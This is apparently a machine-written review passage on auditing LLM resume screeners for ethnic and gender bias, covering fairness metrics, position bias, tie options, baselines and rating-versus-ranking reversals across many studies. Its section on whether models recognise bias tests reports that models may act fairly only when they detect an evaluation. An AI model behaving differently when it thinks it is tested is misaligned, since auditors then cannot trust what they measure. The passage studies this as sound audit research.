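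Speicher and colleagues also found that methods designed to remove differences between groups can increase the inequality within them, sometimes enough to raise total inequality. An employer that chooses a model only for its low disparity between groups could have the same problem. Group averages also cannot show which applicants were wronged. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) criticises group measures because they describe a whole population and cannot locate or explain a single decision.

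### What a gap of four points can hide

Suppose two groups have top-score rates of 10% and 6%, and the employer interviews everyone with the top score. The disparity is only 0.04, but the second group's interview rate is 60% of the first group's. That impact ratio of 0.6 is well below the four-fifths benchmark. With rates of 94% and 90%, the disparity is again 0.04, but the impact ratio is 0.96.

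This matters most for screeners with a large deviation. When few resumes reach the top, all the rates are low, so even large relative differences are small in percentage points. When comparing many groups, the equivalent of the impact ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest, which *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) uses.

Disparity and the lowest-to-highest ratio can disagree about which model treats groups more alike, as they do for two of the models Tan and colleagues tested. Qwen3-8B had a mean top-score rate of 11.1% and a disparity of 3.6 points, while Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean of 67.2% and a disparity of 8.5 points. If eight groups have a mean of m and a disparity of D, the lowest rate must lie between m − 7D/8 and m − D/8. The ratio is therefore between 0.69 and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, which is below 0.8, and between 0.87 and 0.89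 for Mistral, even though Mistral's disparity is more than twice as large.

Ratios have the opposite weakness. Selection rates of 0.2% and 0.1% give a ratio of 0.5, although they differ by only one applicant in a thousand. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) warns that a small shift in the underlying rates can change the ratio a lot. The benchmark may also lose its official backing in the United States. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing the guidelines that contain it.

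Another option is to divide the gap by the largest gap possible at the same average rate, as *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) proposes. For two groups of equal size, the largest possible gap is the ceiling derived above with G = 2. Rates of 10% and 6% have a mean of 8%, so the largest possible gap is 16 points and the normalised gap is 4 / 16 = 0.25. Rates of 52% and 48% also differ by 4 points, but their normalised gap is only 0.04.

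Žliobaitė tried this on income data in which the share of high earners was 19.9 percentage points higher among men than among women. A model trained on the data predicted a high income for fewer people, 20% instead of 25%. The gap in its predictions was smaller, at 18.3 points, but the normalised gap rose from 0.54 to 0.61.

### Are the two scales comparable?

Tan and colleagues put both methods on a scale from 0 to 1 to compare them, but the same behaviour can get a different number under each method. The table shows five scorers under both methods, assuming that the higher score always wins a comparison. The last row gives expected values.

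| Scores | Comparisons: deviation | Comparisons: disparity | Scoring: deviation | Scoring: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 70, all marked copies 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline 80, all marked copies 70 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline 70, four groups 80, four groups 60 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One group 70, everyone else 80 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| All 80, with a 5% chance of 81 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |

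The two methods' deviations differ most in the first and last rows, and in opposite directions. Tan and colleagues found an average deviation of 0.70 for scoring and 0.20 for comparisons. Even a scorer with no preference between groups could produce such a gap, so it is not evidence that the models discriminate more when they score.

Disparities are not fully comparable between the two methods either. In the fourth row, the same scores give a disparity of 0.5 in comparisons and 1 in scoring. In comparisons, the disfavoured group loses to the baseline where the others tie, so it gets half a point less each time. In scoring, it misses the top score completely, so it gets a full point less.

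The same factor of two appears if the chance of an extra point differs between groups. If group g gets 81 with probability q<sub>g</sub> and the baseline with probability q<sub>0</sub>, the group's win rate is

0.5 + (q<sub>g</sub> − q<sub>0</sub>) / 2.

Two groups' win rates then differ by half as much as their top-score rates. Žliobaitė's survey gives the same relation for any yes-or-no outcome. Tan and colleagues found roughly equal disparities under the two methods on average, which could therefore mean that the models treated groups more unequally in comparisons. The size of that difference depends on how often the models produce ties and how widely they spread their scores.

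A researcher can stop groups from cancelling each other out by measuring each group's distance from 0.5 and then averaging the distances. Four groups at 0.7 and four at 0.3 then have a deviation of 0.4 instead of 0, while eight groups at 0.6 stay at 0.2. With this change, zero deviation guarantees zero disparity in comparisons too. The scoring formula would give the same results as before, because all the groups' shortfalls are in the same direction. The drawback is that the measure becomes more sensitive to chance, since groups that land above and below 0.5 by luck no longer offset each other. A comparer that tossed a coin would have an average deviation of about 0.025 in a test the size of Tan and colleagues', up from about 0.01.

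Averaging by group still lets opposite errors on different jobs cancel out. To catch them, the researcher can average the two orders for each pair of resumes, measure how far the result is from 0.5, and then average those distances over all pairs. Under this much stricter test, the coin-tosser's expected deviation rises to 0.5, because the same resume wins both times in half of its pairs.

A researcher who has kept the scores can remove the effect of pool size by comparing each marked copy's score with the baseline's. This takes no extra model runs and gives scoring a win rate that doesn't depend on how many copies are in the pool. In the noise example, the expected deviation falls from 0.83 to 0. The original top-score rate is still worth reporting for employers who interview only the top scorers, because in a pool of 41 a random one-point difference can decide who gets the interview.

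## How much depends on allowing ties and on the order of the resumes?

A comparison test can create a preference that the model doesn't otherwise have. If two resumes are equally good and the prompt forbids a tie, the model still has to pick one, so its choice depends on something irrelevant to the job, such as which resume comes first or which is longer. For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) allowed ties in all the ranking tests in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

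*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets its judge answer "no preference" because a forced choice between two equally good answers would add noise. In a bias test, forced choices can do more harm by consistently favouring one group. Suppose a model breaks every tie in favour of the longer resume, and one group's markers take up a few more words than another's. The first group then wins every tie with the second, even though only length decides the ties.

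### What decides between near-equals

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, studied this with news summaries instead of resumes. Four language models judged pairs of summaries of 200 articles. At first, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. After the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%.

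When ties were forbidden, position became the main influence. The judges picked the same position in both orders, and so contradicted themselves, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. These pairs were hardly more alike than the pairs the judges ranked consistently. Zarei and colleagues conclude that judges fall back on position when they can't distinguish the summaries by quality. Counterfactual resumes are equally good by design, so a model forced to choose between them may rely on position even more often.

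The favoured position also changed with the layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article at the top of the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. With the article at the bottom, the figures were 7% and 26%. Tan and colleagues' prompt puts the job description first, which would favour resume A if the same pattern held for resumes. It may not hold, because Roy and colleagues allowed ties and found that all four of their models favoured the second resume.

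The preference for the first or second resume can also depend on the resumes' quality. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three models to pick the stronger of two resumes of similar quality, across four professions and four quality levels. All three favoured the first resume when both were among the best and the second when both were weak. Llama 3 8B favoured the first resume in the top two levels, but GPT-4o-mini did so only in the top one.

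*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) proposes running each pair once, then correcting for position bias by subtracting the estimated average advantage of a position. This single adjustment would work poorly if the first position helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones.

### What running both orders does and doesn't fix

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. The table shows what happens when a model always picks the first resume.

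| Shown first | Shown second | Model picks | Points for the marked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese copy | Baseline | Chinese copy | 1 |
| Baseline | Chinese copy | Baseline | 0 |
| Malay copy | Baseline | Malay copy | 1 |
| Baseline | Malay copy | Baseline | 0 |

Both groups have a win rate of 0.5, so the deviation and the disparity are both 0. If the researcher had run only the first and last rows, the win rates would be 1 and 0, and the model would seem to discriminate completely against Malay applicants.

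Running each pair in both orders doesn't make the model better at judging applicants. Suppose an employer has 41 applicants and uses a model that always picks the resume it sees first. If the employer runs each pair once, with the earlier application first, the earliest applicant wins all 40 comparisons and the latest wins none, so the ranking is the order of arrival. If the employer runs both orders instead, all 41 applicants tie.

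An auditor who reports only the win rate would miss this fault. Reporting the share of pairs in which the verdict depends on the order would reveal it and takes no extra runs. Repeating the same prompt would not, because a biased model can repeat its answers almost perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared test–retest reliability and position bias in 16 models used as judges. Qwen3 8B had the highest reliability in the study (0.992), but its position bias was among the strongest. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had high reliability (0.988) and position bias above the study's threshold. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs of answers and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them. All three models are among the 18 that Tan and colleagues tested, but these results come from general tasks and may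 not carry over to resumes.

A stricter approach counts a win only if the same resume wins in both orders. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* does this and picks a winner at random when the two results differ. For a bias test, counting these disagreements separately would be more informative, because averaging treats a pair in which each resume wins once the same as a pair with two ties.

Position bias can also hide a real preference. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that assigns a value of 5.1 to one option and 5.0 to another, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the first option always wins because the bonus is larger than the difference in value, so each option wins 50% of the time across the two orders. To represent a higher temperature, they add random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the value of whichever option comes first. The better option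 now wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, an average of 62.5%.

They call a preference "fragile" if it appears only at the higher temperature, and "robust" if the model picks the same option in both orders even at temperature 0. In their experiments, some pairs of resumes that seemed tied at temperature 0 were not, and in one case the model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one resume as the other. If the 0.1 in the example came from an ethnic marker, a test at temperature 0 would show no bias. Tan and colleagues ran their comparisons at temperature 0, so their win rates may understate some models' preferences.

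### Chen and Xiao's test of three tie rules

Chen and Xiao tested three rules on ties in 41,717 comparisons of their 620 resumes, using nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Earlier audits had attributed much of the remaining ethnic signal to the languages that applicants list, so Chen and Xiao gave every version the same language line. Only the ordinary prose hinted at ethnicity, at three levels of obviousness.

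The models could still detect the hints. When asked to name the group, they were right 76% of the time overall and every time when the hints were most obvious. With the faintest hints, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. When the prompt forbade ties, Chen and Xiao found a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, less than half the four-fifths benchmark of 0.8. An auditor who saw only the second result might report severe discrimination.

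The selection-rate ratio works like the impact ratio. If two versions compete only with each other and the model cannot declare a tie, their selection rates add up to 100%. A ratio of 0.39 corresponds to rates of 28% and 72%, since 0.28 / 0.72 ≈ 0.39. Even a very slight lean can produce a ratio this low if it decides every comparison. A model that always broke ties in favour of the same version would have a ratio of 0, the worst possible.

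Allowing ties limits how low the ratio can go if each tie counts as half a win. If 94% of comparisons between two versions are ties, each version gets 47 points out of 100 from ties alone. Even if one version wins all the remaining comparisons, the result is 53 to 47 and the ratio is 0.89. If an auditor drops the ties, the same data give a ratio of 0, based on only 6% of the comparisons.

Chen and Xiao think the ratio of 0.39 results from the forced choice and does not measure how the models value the groups. It appeared together with strong effects of position and of content unrelated to ethnicity, and most of the models no longer had a preference once they could decline to choose. Their scoring test supports this reading, since the groups' average scores were almost identical.

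The forced-choice result still matters for employers whose screening tool has to pick one of two equal applicants. How the tool breaks ties affects those applicants, even if it doesn't reflect a preference for any ethnicity. The ratio of 0.39 describes what such a tool might do with near-identical resumes, but not what it would do with ordinary applicants, who usually differ in something relevant.

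### A tie option isn't always enough

Seven of Chen and Xiao's models used the tie option almost every time, but other models don't use it. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the share of "equal" verdicts ranged from 0% to 26%. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, but offering it still changed the model's choices. When the article came first, the share of pairs in which the model's verdict depended on the order rose from 53% to 70% with the option available.

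GPT-5-mini did declare ties, but inconsistently. With ties allowed and the article first, it picked a different winner in each order for only 13% of pairs, but for another 26% it declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Its verdict therefore changed with the order in 39% of pairs, compared with 27% without a tie option. Across all four judges and both layouts, allowing ties made verdicts more dependent on order in six of eight cases.

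Combining a tie option with a written analysis before the verdict worked better. Zarei and colleagues had the judges assess the summaries on separate criteria, such as coherence and informativeness, and found that the combination cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. The judges then declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases, and consistently named the same winner in only 9% to 29%. An employer who needs a ranking might find so many ties unhelpful, but a bias test with equal resumes ought to produce them. Zarei and colleagues did not check the verdicts against human opinion, so they showed that the verdicts became more consistent but not whether they became more accurate.

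### The choice of baseline

Tan and colleagues' baseline leaves out the section on languages and interests, so each comparison measures the combined effect of having the section and of what it contains.

When the models in Chen and Xiao's study chose, they picked a version with group-neutral added text at a rate of 0.648, compared with 0.588 to 0.634 for versions whose added text hinted at an ethnic group. If these versions had been compared only with one another, their rates would have averaged 0.5. All the rates are higher than that, so the added text helped whether or not it hinted at a group. A researcher who tested only one ethnic version and found a win rate of 0.63 could easily misread a preference for longer resumes as a preference for that group.

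A baseline filled with group-neutral content would remove most of this effect, but the result would then depend on the filler. If the neutral copy lists chess and the marked copies list team sports, a model that favours signs of teamwork will prefer all the marked copies. A researcher could use several fillers and check whether the groups rank in the same order with each one.

Tan and colleagues checked whether models prefer longer resumes and found almost no correlation between length and win rate (−0.02 on average). However, their test measures win rates only for marked copies, which all contain the extra section. The correlation can show whether a longer section does better than a shorter one, but not whether having a section is better than having none.

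The shared baseline also makes it harder to see how two groups would do against each other. Suppose one group's win rate against the baseline is 0.65 and another's is 0.60. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group's odds against the baseline are 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 and the second group's are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.50. The odds in a direct comparison are the ratio of the two:

1.86 / 1.50 = 1.24, or a win rate of about 0.55.

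The first group would therefore win about 55% of direct comparisons with the second, not 65%. The second group shares most of the first group's advantage over the baseline.

Near the ends of the scale, the same calculation can show a bigger difference than the win rates suggest. In Tan and colleagues' test with only a language line added, GPT-5-mini gave the Chinese-associated version a win rate of 0.89 and the lowest-placed version about 0.76. Even the lowest-placed version beat the resume without a language line about three times out of four, so most of the effect comes from having the line at all. But the two win rates, though only 0.13 apart, correspond to odds of about 8.1 and 3.1, which implies that the Chinese-associated version would win about 72% of direct comparisons with the lowest-placed one.

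These estimates assume that the model's preferences fit a single scale. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on answers from different chatbots in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent rankings (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) for 4% of the instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and for 8% when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so for over 20% in every case. Changing the baseline also changed the ranking of the chatbots. Counterfactual resumes are even more closely matched, so researchers studying two groups should compare them directly with each other as well as with a baseline.

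### Why did models in the Singapore study still have preferences?

Tan and colleagues call their comparisons a forced choice, but their prompt allows ties. A ban on ties therefore can't explain why they found preferences when most of Chen and Xiao's models showed none. Their win rates don't show how often the models chose a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, a win rate of 0.6 could mean 60% wins and 40% losses, or 20% wins and 80% ties.

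The section missing from the baseline resume probably explains part of the difference, because it gives the model a visible reason to choose one resume over the other. Consistent with this, the average win rates for all four ethnicities were above 0.5. Vohra and Ravikiran's models declared a tie every time when candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, but in that comparison every candidate had one listed. The missing section can't by itself explain why some groups did better than others, since all eight groups competed against the same baseline.

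The language lines are a better candidate for that. Chen and Xiao kept them identical, while Tan and colleagues varied them, and the test with only a language line shows that languages alone can separate the groups. Nobody has run the reverse test, which would keep Tan and colleagues' activities and hobbies but list the same languages on every copy. Tan and colleagues did remove markers step by step, but they measured only how well models could still guess ethnicity and gender, not how the verdicts changed.

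The other markers also differ between the studies. Chen and Xiao put theirs into prose, while Tan and colleagues listed deliberately stereotypical activities, some with leadership roles. It is unclear whether the markers in the Singapore resumes were stronger or just looked more like qualifications.

The choice of models may also matter. Tan and colleagues tested both proprietary and open-weight models, and two of them, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, used ties inconsistently or hardly at all in Zarei and colleagues' experiment. Both resume studies included Qwen3-14B, so a researcher could run it on both sets of resumes with the same prompt. If it declared ties on one set and chose candidates on the other, the difference would come from the resumes. The wording of the prompt could matter too, but that is also untested. Tan and colleagues tell the model to evaluate the resumes "critically" and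 decide which candidate is stronger, and only then mention a tie.

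## Does the favoured group change when models rank applicants instead of rating them?

A model might favour a group when it rates people one at a time and disfavour the same group when it ranks them side by side. An employer who audits the model's scores but uses it for comparisons could then misjudge which applicants are at a disadvantage. Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that such differences in format help explain why studies of bias in language models contradict each other. One of Lukk's examples is a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B by Nghiem and colleagues. Both models preferred female names when they chose from a set of job candidates, but assigned women lower salaries than equally qualified men when they judged candidates one at a time.

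### Why the direction might change

Comparing candidates may reveal associations that judging them one at a time misses. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from psychology, where people's implicit biases predict their choices between two candidates better than their judgments of one. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests, and on one set of ambiguous questions it correctly answered 98% of the time that it didn't have enough information. Bai and colleagues then had it write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate and asked which of them should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job. The models tested are now old, and the question pushed them to treat the two candidates differently.

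Coarse scores may also hide small preferences. Suppose a model's underlying score for a resume is 7.30 with a man's name and 7.35 with a woman's, but it reports only whole numbers. Both versions get a 7, though the woman's would win a direct comparison. The preference would still show up in the average across a large test. If the underlying scores are spread evenly, a 0.05 bonus lifts about 5% of the women's resumes to the next whole score, which raises their average by about 0.05. Rounding therefore makes the preference harder to see in individual cases but doesn't reverse it.

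The third proposed mechanism is that models detect an obvious bias test and treat all applicants equally. Four copies of a resume with four names look more like a test than one resume does. Detecting the test could make a preference disappear in side-by-side comparisons, but it would reverse it only if the model overcorrected. Hidden associations are therefore the most direct explanation for a real reversal.

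### Resumes with men's and women's names

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested both formats on the same resumes. Language models wrote 700 resumes and 700 job descriptions for 70 professions. For each job, 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, chose between two resumes from that job's profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again.

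The 22 models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions. Every model favoured women, and women were chosen more often than men in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", using each label equally often for men and women, the models chose both genders equally often, which confirms that the names caused the gap.

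The models also rated each resume alone from 1 to 10. Women again did better, but by only 0.09 standard deviations. No single model showed a significant difference. This is hard to reconcile with the very strong pooled result unless the tests for single models used less data. If the score differences roughly follow a bell curve, we would expect women to win at most about 54% of comparisons with a gap this small. They won 56.9%, so comparing the resumes seems to have strengthened the preference for women, but did not reverse it.

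The order of the resumes had a larger effect than the names. The models chose the first resume 63.5% of the time, 27 percentage points more often than the second, while the gap between the genders was 14 points. Only one of the 22 models favoured the second position. Each gender came first equally often, so order does not explain the preference for women. But the models could not choose a tie, and a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap in how often each candidate is chosen.

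The preference also depends on whether being chosen helps or harms the person. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, tested 20 models in 24 situations where they had to choose between a man and a woman. The models picked the woman 56.4% of the time when being chosen was good for the person, as with a promotion or a mortgage, and 48.7% of the time when it was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction. A habit of naming women would, on its own, have raised both figures above 50%. If such a habit adds the same amount in both cases, it accounts for about 2.5 of the 6.4 points above 50% in the good cases, and better treatment of women accounts for the other 4 or so.

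### A reversal in charitable aid

FairFund-Bench is about charitable aid, not hiring. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, then added names that suggested one of four racial groups and one of two genders, making 600 requests. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, and divided $10,000 among several people.

The side-by-side tests had a transparent and a disguised version. In a transparent test of race, the requests were identical except for the names. In a disguised test, the people also had different stories, and Lukk rotated the names across them so that no group had more sympathetic stories overall.

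When the models rated requests singly, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked requests, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, but the confidence interval includes zero, and Black claimants showed no effect. The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, and it is small. The gap would be about the same if an Asian claimant swapped places with a White claimant ranked directly below them once in every 30 rankings.

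The models always rated one request alone and ranked several together, so FairFund-Bench cannot separate the effect of asking for a ranking from the effect of seeing other claimants. The ranking prompt did not allow ties. Some models gave them anyway, and Lukk excluded those answers as invalid. Including them changed the Asian gap only slightly, from 0.067 to 0.065.

In the transparent version, where only race or only gender differed, the median model always gave everyone the same amount. In the disguised version, it did so in 2% of race tests and 28% of gender tests. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 in the transparent version to $121 in the disguised one.

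Lukk suggests that the models recognised the transparent tests, but also considers that the prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data, or that an equal split may be the right answer. Noise could also explain part of the increase. The averages are based on the size of each model's gap, whichever group came out ahead, so chance differences do not cancel out. If each person's share varied by $500 for reasons unrelated to race, chance alone would produce an average gap of more than $50. There is no such noise when models split the money equally.

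### The same test in hiring

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. In each domain, they put 40 names on 12 applications. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked sets of four. In the disguised sets, the four applications differed in quality, and the strong ones were given to each group equally often.

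The study compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in all three domains and all three formats. None of these 36 contrasts was significant after correction for the number of tests.

In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', about half the advantage that Lukk found in aid. The rating effect and the ranking effect differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so Vohra and Ravikiran added more rankings. With 750 disguised sets, the average ranks of Black and White applicants differed by 0.008 positions. They concluded that any ranking penalty in hiring is at most 0.052 positions, smaller than the 0.067 in FairFund-Bench.

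However, this bound comes from Black applicants, while the clear penalty in Lukk's rankings was for Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran's result for Asian applicants in hiring is much less precise. The difference between the rating and ranking effects was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24. The rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could have missed a penalty as small as Lukk's.

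To check that their method could find bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish the results for gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. Being listed first had a detectable effect, improving an application's rank by 0.11 positions. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the data do not show which of the two is really larger.

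Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so their results do not rule out a reversal in which group is favoured when a model must rank applicants without ties. Castleman and colleagues found that letting models decline to choose changed how often they selected equally qualified candidates from different groups. Banning ties would probably matter most for near-identical applicants. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, where the applications differed in quality, the models did not use ties to treat applicants as equals, so a ban might have changed little.

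### Do models recognise bias tests?

When four applications differed only in names suggesting different races, Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied them every time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not specific to race and don't by themselves suggest that the models hide a racial preference when they detect a test.

Lukk reads the equal splits in the aid experiment as specific to race and gender, because the models rarely split the money equally when only the cause of the need differed. But many donors would think it matters whether someone lost a job through a layoff or through drinking. A hobby is a better control because, like a name, it gives no reason to treat people differently.

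Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what the requests were for, first with a multiple-choice question and then with an open-ended one. The table shows how often the models called a request a test of fairness or bias.

| Request | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names from different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
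| Disguised comparison of races | 70% | 2% |
| Disguised comparison with no demographic difference | 74% | 5% |

The models labelled 74% of the comparisons in the last row as fairness tests, even though these compared no groups, so the multiple-choice question seems to have suggested the answer. The models' descriptions in their own words are more informative and indicate that disguising a comparison works.

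Identical content and recognition of the test always occurred together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the ties. Identical applications warrant a tie whether or not a model suspects a test. Recognition also poorly explains the small advantage Black applicants had in ratings. In their own words, the models never described an application shown alone as a bias test. Two models that reasoned before answering gave Black applicants a much smaller advantage (0.009 points instead of 0.075), but were no more likely to identify the test.

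### Other hiring studies that used both formats

The largest apparent reversal in hiring comes from *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models on resumes from ten fields. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the versions with female names higher than those with male names in eight of the ten fields, and the average gap across all ten was 0.06 points on a five-point scale. But when it ranked a man against a woman, it put the man first about 89% of the time (an average rank of 1.11). Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave women slightly higher scores but ranked men first 63% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B ranked women first 75% and 62% of the time, respectively.

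There are several reasons to doubt these figures. The two resumes in a ranking came from different original resumes, so one could have been better. Wen and colleagues do not describe rotating the order, and they report no significance tests for the ranks. GPT-4o's average ranks were 1.50 for men and 1.15 for women, but the two averages must add up to 3 if one candidate always comes first and the other second. The published scores for male and female names are also identical for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in all ten fields, which looks like a copying error.

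Hoffmann and colleagues found almost no average effect of names when Gemini 2.0 Flash scored freelance developers one at a time. On the ten-point scale, female names added 0.002 points and Arabic names 0.001. Names had more weight when the model ranked developers in random groups of three. These weights are absolute values, so they do not show which group benefited. They are also shares of a total, so the share for names can rise just because other attributes, such as experience and reputation, have less weight. Hoffmann and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

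In the scoring results, a female name made no difference on average for developers. For writers of search-optimised web content, female names lowered the score and Arabic names raised it slightly. The favoured group can therefore depend on the job, even when the model and format stay the same.

### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models using the same format. They showed each model one applicant at a time and asked whether to offer a phone interview, yes or no. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, which was typical of Black Americans in one profile and White Americans in the other.

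GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, answered yes for applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference. The gender gap changed similarly, from 1.92 points in favour of men to 1.85 in favour of women and then to roughly zero.

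Studies that test models from different years can thus disagree even if they use the same format. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, may explain the shift. But they tested only one model from 2023, which cannot represent a whole generation. That model also approved 91% of applicants, while the later models approved between 13% and 78%.

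### Format, generation or materials?

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) showed five models one resume at a time and asked for a salary estimate. They made male and female versions of 2,484 resumes with the same work history, education and skills. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from descriptions such as "technical" in the male versions and "understanding" in the female versions. When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that answered as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that answered as a senior expert.

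GPT-4o-mini was among the models in four of the studies.

| Study | Task | Result for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to one applicant | Favoured women by 1.85 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate one applicant's salary | Favoured men by $899 |
| Rozado | Choose between two applicants | Favoured women |
| Wen and colleagues | Rank two applicants | Ranked women first 75% of the time |

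The model favoured different genders in the two tests with one applicant, and both comparisons agreed with the yes-or-no test. For this model, the question seems to matter more than whether it sees one applicant or two. A salary estimate may reflect what men and women actually earn, whereas a hiring decision depends on who suits the job. This would also fit the contradictory results of Nghiem and colleagues, who switched from choosing candidates to setting salaries. The four studies also used different materials, and the male-coded wording in Keita and colleagues' resumes accounts for some of the $899.

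Small flaws in the materials can also create a false reversal. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's additional tests, a reworded prompt seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. They then found that Black names had appeared on weaker applications more often than White names had. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

The evidence that format alone reverses a preference is weak, especially in hiring. Lukk found a clear reversal for one group in charitable aid, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not detect one in hiring. Wen and colleagues reported a larger reversal, but their data are doubtful. There is better evidence that format changes the size of a preference, as in Rozado's experiments. Tan and colleagues found similar average disparities under both methods, but this doesn't rule out a reversal, because the disparities don't show which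 groups were favoured.

Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's aid requests on their own five models to see whether the materials explained the different results. The estimates matched Lukk's in direction, with an advantage for Black claimants in ratings and a disadvantage for Asian claimants in rankings, but both confidence intervals included zero. Their models were also newer than most of those in the other studies and may have weaker preferences. A researcher could test this by giving the same five models Rozado's resumes, with and without a tie option. If women still won about 57% of forced choices, the models' newness would not explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found so little preference.

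## When does a small gap in scores become an unequal shortlist?

An audit may average the scores of all applicants, but an employer interviews only those with the highest scores. Two groups can have almost the same average score and still get interviews at clearly different rates. The difference depends on what share of applicants the employer interviews and on how each group's scores are distributed.

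### How a strict cutoff enlarges a gap

Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and one group's mean is 0.1 standard deviations higher. If the standard deviation is 10 points on a 100-point scale, the gap is one point. Now compare one random applicant from each group. The difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √2, so the applicant from the higher-scoring group wins with a probability of

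Φ(0.1 / √2) = 52.8%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If winning the pair counts as selection, the impact ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher) is 47.2 / 52.8 = 0.89.

If the cutoff is c standard deviations above the lower group's mean, the employer selects a fraction 1 − Φ(c) of the lower group and 1 − Φ(c − 0.1) of the higher group. The last column of the table shows the gap in means at which the impact ratio falls to 0.8.

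| Selection rule | Lower group | Higher group | Impact ratio | Gap in means that gives 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win a pair against the other group | 47.2% | 52.8% | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Cutoff that admits 50% of the lower group | 50% | 54.0% | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Cutoff that admits 10% of the lower group | 10% | 11.9% | 0.84 | 0.13 |
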